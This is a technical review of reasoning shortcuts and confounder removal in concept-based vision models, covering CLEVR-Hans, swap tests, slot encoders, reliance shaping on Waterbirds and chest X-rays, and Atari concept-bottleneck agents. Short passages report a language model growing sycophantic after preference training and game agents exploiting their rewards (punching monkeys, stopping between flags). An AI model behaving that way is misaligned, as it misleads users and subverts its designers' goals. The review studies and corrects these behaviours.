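Gray is especially vulnerable because no true rule in CLEVR-Hans3 mentions gray or red, so training on the class labels doesn't teach an encoder to distinguish the two or name them correctly. The attribute a user most wants to penalize may therefore be one that the labels don't help the encoder learn.

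According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of possible reasoning shortcuts depends on four things:

- the rules
- the combinations of concepts in the training data
- the training loss
- the range of functions that the encoder can learn

Several concept assignments can fit a task even when the training data covers every case. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* includes a program that counts them. For three yes-or-no concepts under the rule "an odd number of them are true", 24 assignments fit with full coverage. There are six ways to order the concepts, and for each order, reversing the values of none or any two of them leaves the answer unchanged. With only one training example, 192 assignments fit.

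In CLE4EVR, the suite's CLEVR-like task, a model must decide whether a scene contains two objects with the same shape and color. If some combinations never appear in training, the model can confuse whole objects, for example by treating blue cones as red pyramids and vice versa. This confusion doesn't change the answer as long as matching objects still match.

Experiments on other tasks in the suite show that a model can predict labels much better than it predicts concepts. On an addition task with handwritten digits, one neuro-symbolic system scored 0.94 out of 1 for its sums but 0.06 for identifying the digits. On simulated driving scenes, the same system scored 0.80 for its actions and 0.49 for its concepts. Its score for actions fell to 0.62 under new traffic rules that allowed emergency vehicles to cross red lights.

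### Which wrong concepts do models learn?

The rules may allow a wrong assignment that training never produces. Xu (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* by asking which renamings of concept values leave all the rules satisfied. For CLE4EVR's rule, such renamings account for every alternative solution. Xu then trained 20 models on that rule, using synthetic inputs instead of rendered scenes. The models made 20,223 concept errors that left the label correct, and all of these errors fit such a renaming.

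In arithmetic with handwritten digits, all 94 of the reasoning shortcuts that Xu observed occurred when the target product was zero. If one factor is zero, misreading the other doesn't change the product. Twelve other target values also allowed wrong readings, but no model learned them. When Xu changed the rule so that seven behaved like zero, the errors occurred with seven instead.

Analyzing the rules can therefore show where a model might learn a concept incorrectly, but we have to examine the trained model to find out whether it did. When no attribute labels are available, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models and comparing their concepts. If the models disagree, some of their concepts may be wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are correct.

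### Attribute labels can share a confounder

Labels for the concepts themselves are the most direct protection against reasoning shortcuts, but they work less well if two concepts nearly always occur together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using the CLEVR program with six shapes as the concepts. Each training image came with a list of the shapes in it, but not their positions.

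In one experiment, a pair of shapes always appeared together or not at all in the training images. The network was then tested on images without this link. When the pair was a torus and an icosphere (a faceted ball), accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere. The network had apparently learned to find the torus and used it to predict both. When the pair was a torus and a cube, accuracy fell to 44.0% for the cube and to 77.2% for the cylinder, which wasn't part of the pair.

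With the full training set, the icosphere's accuracy dropped only when the correlation reached about 0.9. With smaller training sets, it dropped at lower correlations. A test set with the same correlation as the training data didn't reveal the problem.

At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to images that contained only one of the two shapes raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere, and from 75.6% to 83.2% for a cube that usually appeared with a cone. This can't work if the correlation is perfect, because there are no such images.

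### What the frozen encoder prevents

The encoder in the 2021 model avoids most of these problems. It was trained on CLEVR scenes with independent attributes and labels for every object, so it couldn't do well by using one object to predict another. It also wasn't trained on the CLEVR-Hans classes, so training didn't reward it for hiding class information in the "cube" score.

The encoder then stayed fixed, so the penalty could change how the model used the "gray" column but not what the column meant. This protection also depends on the labels, because freezing a badly trained encoder would preserve its mistakes.

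If the encoder and the reasoning module train together, the class labels can change the meaning of the columns, and a concept can end up encoded where the penalty doesn't apply. Continuing to train on attribute labels reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it. Marconato and colleagues note that in the worst case, ruling out every reasoning shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. In their overview, concept labels prevented reasoning shortcuts on a CLEVR task but not on real driving scenes.

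Labeling every combination is rarely possible, but some safeguards need fewer labels. One is to tie each concept to a few labeled examples and classify new objects by their similarity to those examples. Another is to require that the model can reconstruct the image from its concepts. This discourages the model from giving two different-looking objects the same description, but the model can still consistently swap the names of two concepts.

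Users can also look at what a concept responds to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* pairs its concepts with typical pieces of training images, so a user can check whether the pieces listed under "gray" are gray and relabel or remove the ones that aren't.

### Swapping the attribute

The most direct test of independence is to change the attribute, keep everything else the same, and compare the predictions. For the large cube, a program would set the cube's color in each object table to each of the other seven values and count how often the predicted class changes. It should replace gray with another color instead of deleting it, because a cube without a color never occurs.

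This test works on the confounded validation images, so a user could run it without clean images and before collecting any new data. It would expose both the function with zero gradients and Model B. It also covers every possible color for each table, because there are only eight. If no prediction changed in the 750 validation images of class 1, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of similar images would be affected.

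*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* tracked a related quantity during training, the estimated effect of the shortcut variable on the prediction. Only one of the methods it tested reduced this effect when the shortcut was correlated with concepts that had no column of their own.

Swapping entries in the table tests only the reasoning module. Testing the whole model requires changing the cube's color in the image, which the CLEVR program can do by re-rendering the scene. Comparing the object tables for the two images can then help locate the problem. If the "cube" score changes along with the color, the encoder is letting color information into the shape entries. If only the color entries change and the predicted class still changes, the reasoning module is using color.

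Editing real photographs is harder. Heidemann and colleagues removed parts of bird photographs by hand and found that a network still confidently predicted details of a bird's bill after they had removed the bill. They also suggest a test that needs no editing, which compares how accurately the network predicts a concept on images where two correlated concepts agree and on images where only one is present. A large difference suggests that the network is using one concept to predict the other.

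A model that always answers "class 1" would pass every swap test, so the penalized model also has to be accurate on images in which the confounder no longer predicts the class, as in the CLEVR-Hans test set. Stammer and colleagues report this accuracy but no swap tests, so we don't know how many of the model's remaining errors come from color. To find out, someone could re-render the misclassified class 1 test images with a gray cube. If the model then gets them right, it is still using the color.

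## Does the approach carry over to real images and real users?

Unlike CLEVR scenes, photographs don't come with a complete list of attributes. A dog's coat has a color, pattern, length and texture, and a model could use any of these as a shortcut. Giving each object its own row in a table is also harder, because real objects overlap, have parts and blend into the background.

Researchers have made progress on both problems, mostly by building on large pretrained models, but few have tested whether a user can then remove a shortcut.

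### Objects and attributes in photographs

For photographs, the closest counterpart to the 2021 model is *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), also from Darmstadt. A pretrained detector finds the objects and crops them out. A second pretrained model describes each crop and the whole picture with a few words from a large vocabulary. A linear classifier then predicts the class from these words. Only the classifier needs training, so nobody has to label attributes.

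The hardest test was COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted into ten classes by logical rules about objects, such as "a pair of pets". Accuracy was 58.8% with words for the whole picture only, and 68.8% when words for the objects were added. Allowing more words for the whole picture gave only 60.0%, so most of the gain came from looking at objects separately. The gain also depended on the detector, which had been trained on the same collection of photographs. With a general-purpose segmentation model instead, accuracy was 62.4%. On four other tasks, adding objects raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.9 points.

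Most versions of the model combine the words from all the crops before classifying. The classifier may receive "gray" and "cube" without any indication of whether they describe the same object, so a rule about the cube's color can't be applied. Versions that keep the crops separate avoid this problem but were generally less accurate. The paper didn't test shortcut removal, and it acknowledges that describing objects separately doesn't prevent shortcuts.

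Slots have their own problems on photographs. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) asked a language model questions about pictures, with slots as its only visual input. On GQA, a standard set of such questions, the best slots gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for features from DINOv2, a widely used vision network, and 38.2% for random noise. This is a respectable result for seven slots against 196 DINOv2 vectors. On questions written so that the answer changes with the picture, the slots did much worse than DINOv2, at 4.2% compared with 8.4%.

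The slots often split an object between them, which is a more serious problem for attribute feedback. On questions that came with outlines of the relevant objects, the best slot model answered 67.6% correctly. Weighting each correct answer by how well the slots' outlines fitted those objects lowered the score to 39.2%. When Singh and colleagues counted only the slots that contributed most to the answer, the score fell to 13.9%. A rule about one row of the object table would miss whatever the model had stored about that object in other rows.

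In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the gray cube. They trained models on computer-drawn scenes that left out some combinations of attributes, then asked the models about objects with those combinations. In one setting, slots gave 71.1% accuracy and DINOv2 features gave 58.8%. With more varied training scenes and a larger question-answering network, DINOv2 was slightly ahead, at 85.4% against 82.5%. Slots therefore help most when data, variety or computing power is limited.

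Kapl and colleagues also trained a model on the true attributes of every object, but it still did notably worse on unseen combinations as the variety of training objects shrank. This fits the result on CLEVR-Hans, where a model with named attributes still used the shortcut. However, the scenes Kapl and colleagues used contained no planted shortcut for a user to remove.

Recent work has reduced the number of labels needed. In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) trained a slot-based encoder with attribute labels for only a small share of the images and passed its output to a program that learns logical rules. With labels for 15% of the CLEVR-Hans3 training images, test accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 91.3% for the 2021 penalty. With 5% it was 97.0%, but with 1% it fell to 71.2% and varied widely between runs.

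This success didn't extend to CLEVR-Hans7, where the same system reached 89.1% with 15% of the labels, below the penalized 2021 model's 95.0%. Part of the difference comes from the rule learner, which reached only 93.6% even when given the true object tables.

Color was the hardest attribute to learn from few labels. With labels for 1% of the ordinary CLEVR images, the better version of the encoder identified size correctly 94% of the time but color only 37% of the time. Labeling 15% of the images raised color accuracy to 85%, which is still too low to be a good basis for a rule such as "ignore gray".

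Tiwari and colleagues also used real photographs of skin lesions. The "concepts" were the diagnosis, the location on the body, and the patient's sex and age, which the encoder predicted with an average accuracy of 73.4%. These are facts from a patient's record rather than visible attributes of objects. They tested for confounders only on CLEVR-Hans.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) did test object-based methods on shortcuts in photographs. Its method used segmentation models to outline each object, removed the rest of the picture and classified what was left. On pictures with misleading backgrounds, this gave 78.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when the outlines came from a slot-based model.

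The difficult step is choosing which outlined object to classify. One of the study's two selection methods uses the correct label, which a real user wouldn't have. Rubinstein and colleagues included it to measure what could be achieved with good outlines. With either method, cutting out an object keeps its color, a limitation shared by other masks.

### Penalizing a direction inside a network

A newer approach, "reliance shaping", keeps the penalty but does not use the object table. It penalizes a prediction's dependence on a concept inside a large pretrained model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) developed it at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, cites the 2021 paper among earlier work that trains on explanations.

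At a chosen layer, the network has turned the picture into a list of numbers, z. A concept corresponds to a direction v, which describes how z changes when the concept changes. If s(z) is the score that the rest of the network computes for a class, the simplest version of the penalty is

penalty = λ · average over images of (∇s(z) · v)²

The term in parentheses measures how fast the score changes as z moves along v. In an object table, the direction for one gray entry would have a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and the formula would become a gradient penalty on that entry. Another version builds the swap test into training by replacing the amount of the concept in one picture with the amount in another and penalizing any change in the score.

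Fel and colleagues tested the method on their own version of Waterbirds, the task of telling landbirds from waterbirds. The training set had 2,066 birds, with every waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of land.

To find the background direction, they took 64 birds and placed each one on both backgrounds, which made 128 images. They averaged the difference in z between the two versions of each bird:

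v = δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = average of (z on water − z on land)

This step needs no labels for the birds. The resulting direction mostly reflects the background, because both images in a pair show the same bird.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background. With the whole network trained and no penalty, it was 51.6%. With the penalty at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. At a middle layer, the penalty gave 86% to 94%. (A network that used only the background would get 0% in its worst group, so even the uncorrected network partly recognized the birds.)

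This is a large improvement on a perfectly confounded data set, but the user supplied more than the statement "ignore the background". The 64 pairs break the misleading pattern, as did the clean images that helped Turan and colleagues' classifier. Anyone who has such pairs could also label the birds and add the pairs to the training set.

When the pretrained network stayed frozen, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Using the average difference as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using a direction from a classifier trained on the same images to detect the background gave about 80%.

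A good detector can give the penalty a bad direction. Suppose z has two numbers that share the same random variation from picture to picture, and water raises only the first, by 1. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the variation, so its direction is (1, −1), ignoring scale. A bird classifier with weights (1, 1) has a gradient of 1 − 1 = 0 along that direction, so its penalty is zero even though its score rises by 1 when water appears. The average difference between pictures with and without water is (1, 0), and a penalty along that direction pushes the first weight to zero.

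The direction can also become outdated during training. When Fel and colleagues kept it fixed while training the whole network, the network came to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they recomputed the direction every 100 training steps. The 2021 model didn't need this because its encoder was frozen.

### Conditional rules and chest X-rays

A user may want a model to ignore something only in certain pictures. Fel and colleagues handle this by switching each penalty on only when a second concept is present:

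penalty = λ · average over images of Σ_k [context k is present] · (reliance on attribute k)²

The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks z into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For pictures of English springer spaniels, the rule was to rely on the tongue when it is visible and otherwise on the ears. Heat maps showed that the trained classifier switched between the two as intended, and covering parts of the pictures confirmed this. This shows that the method can train a classifier to follow a conditional rule, although this particular rule has no practical use.

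The medical test is closer to a real use. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced data. Adding the penalty, with a direction computed from labeled drains, closed most of that gap.

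They then asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the shortcut. It examined 120 features that separated the two classes well and scored each one on how likely it was to be irrelevant to the disease. It picked out drains, but also heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border. Penalizing several directions built from these features matched or beat balanced training in several cases.

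The researchers didn't tell the language model which patients had drains, but the experiment still depended on that information. The program built the directions by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays within each class, using 600 images that the researchers had balanced by drain. In the confounded training set, every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain, so there would have been little to compare. The researchers also chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on balanced validation images. Each test group has 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and small leads over balanced training are weak evidence of a real improvement.

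### A direction or an entry in a table?

A user can define a concept as a direction using only examples with and without it, without writing a complete vocabulary or labeling every object's attributes. The user can also start from a network that already handles photographs well.

Directions also work for tasks without objects. Fel and colleagues applied the penalty to OLMo 3, a language model that had become more likely to give in to users' objections after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A second language model classified fewer than 1% of those pairs as sycophantic, and filtering the data helped little. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept this behavior near its earlier level while keeping the benefits of the training.

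On real images, the approach mainly loses the link between an attribute and its object. In the bird and X-ray tests, z describes the whole picture. If z did the same for class 2 of CLEVR-Hans, a direction for "metal" couldn't separate the sphere's metal from the cube's. A conditional rule such as "when a small sphere is present, ignore metal" doesn't solve this, because it would apply to every class 2 image and penalize the cube's metal too.

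A user also has to suspect that the model relies on a concept before looking for the concept's direction, whereas an object table lists every attribute with a score. Sparse autoencoder features partly solve this problem, but someone has to interpret them first.

None of these image experiments included an attribute as hard to separate as the gray of the cube. Backgrounds, drains, tongues and ears all occupy separate regions of an image, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation could have dealt with the Waterbirds shortcut. The earlier experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, which penalized a direction for brightness in hand X-rays, is still the better evidence for inseparable attributes.

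It may be possible to combine the two approaches by finding directions within each object's slot. *LinSlot* (2026) does this to look for attributes without labels.

### Who supplies the corrections?

The simulated user in the CLEVR-Hans experiments always had the right answer. GPT-4, which revised the learned concepts for the Sudoku puzzles in *Neural Concept Binder*, was less reliable.

GPT-4's revisions helped when there were only a few example pictures for each digit, but did harm when there were ten. One likely reason is that a few examples aren't enough for a program to learn which concepts matter, so a shorter list helps even if it has mistakes. With more examples the program can learn this without the revisions, which then only remove useful information. The simulated person's corrections also helped most when examples were scarce.

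A current model would probably describe the objects more consistently than GPT-4 did. But a correction that sounds reasonable can still remove something the task needs, so the user should check accuracy after each revision.

There is little evidence from real people. Teso and Kersting ran an early study with 17 undergraduates, who watched a model learn over several rounds. When the students saw only its predictions, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. When they also saw explanations, their trust changed in line with what the model had learned. But the students didn't have to correct anything, and the experiments on corrections used simulated users.

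A larger question is whether people can work with a long list of concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested whether people can read an explanation, which they must do before they can correct it. Participants had to recognize concepts in photographs and use them to predict a model's output, with explanations of different lengths.

Neither study measured a model retrained to ignore an attribute that users had named. So it is unclear how often users would notice the problem, choose the right scope for a rule such as "ignore gray", or tell the model to ignore an attribute that the class depends on.

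### Corrections for game-playing agents

Some of the best evidence that named concepts help people find shortcuts comes from video games. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train agents to play nine Atari games from a list of objects and their properties.

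Fixed formulas turn the object list into relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and a program then converts the network into a readable decision tree. Unlike the CLEVR-Hans table, this representation has separate entries for relations, so a user can object to the model using a particular distance.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the correlation between their heights was 99.6%. Ordinary agents trained on pixels had learned the same kind of shortcut. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both kinds of agent played no better than chance.

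Heat maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable. Nobody had planted the shortcut, and Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown, so finding it is stronger evidence for concept-level explanations than a benchmark in which the researchers know what to look for.

Deleting the opponent from the object list and training again corrected the problem. The new agent could play with the opponent invisible, and its score in the normal game didn't drop. This method removes the opponent from the input instead of penalizing the agent for relying on it, and it works because an agent can win at Pong without seeing its opponent.

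The researchers also used concepts to add rewards:

extra reward = Σ_g α_g · g

Each g is a named quantity, such as a distance or speed, and α_g sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it. In Kangaroo, agents had learned to collect points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. Rewarding them for moving toward the young kangaroo led them to complete the level. Skiing gives the reward for passing between flags only at the end, so the researchers added rewards for approaching the flags and for speed.

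| Average score | Agent trained on pixels | Concepts, no guidance | Concepts with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

Feedback that uses named concepts can still be wrong. The first extra reward in Skiing depended only on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers added the reward for speed.

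Delfosse and colleagues gave the guidance themselves, so these experiments don't show how well other users would do. The object list was also almost perfect, because it came from the game's memory instead of the screen. When they hid 5% of the objects and added small errors to the positions, neural versions of the agents did about as well in every game except Kangaroo. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaces the list from memory with an object detector that learns from the screen without labels.
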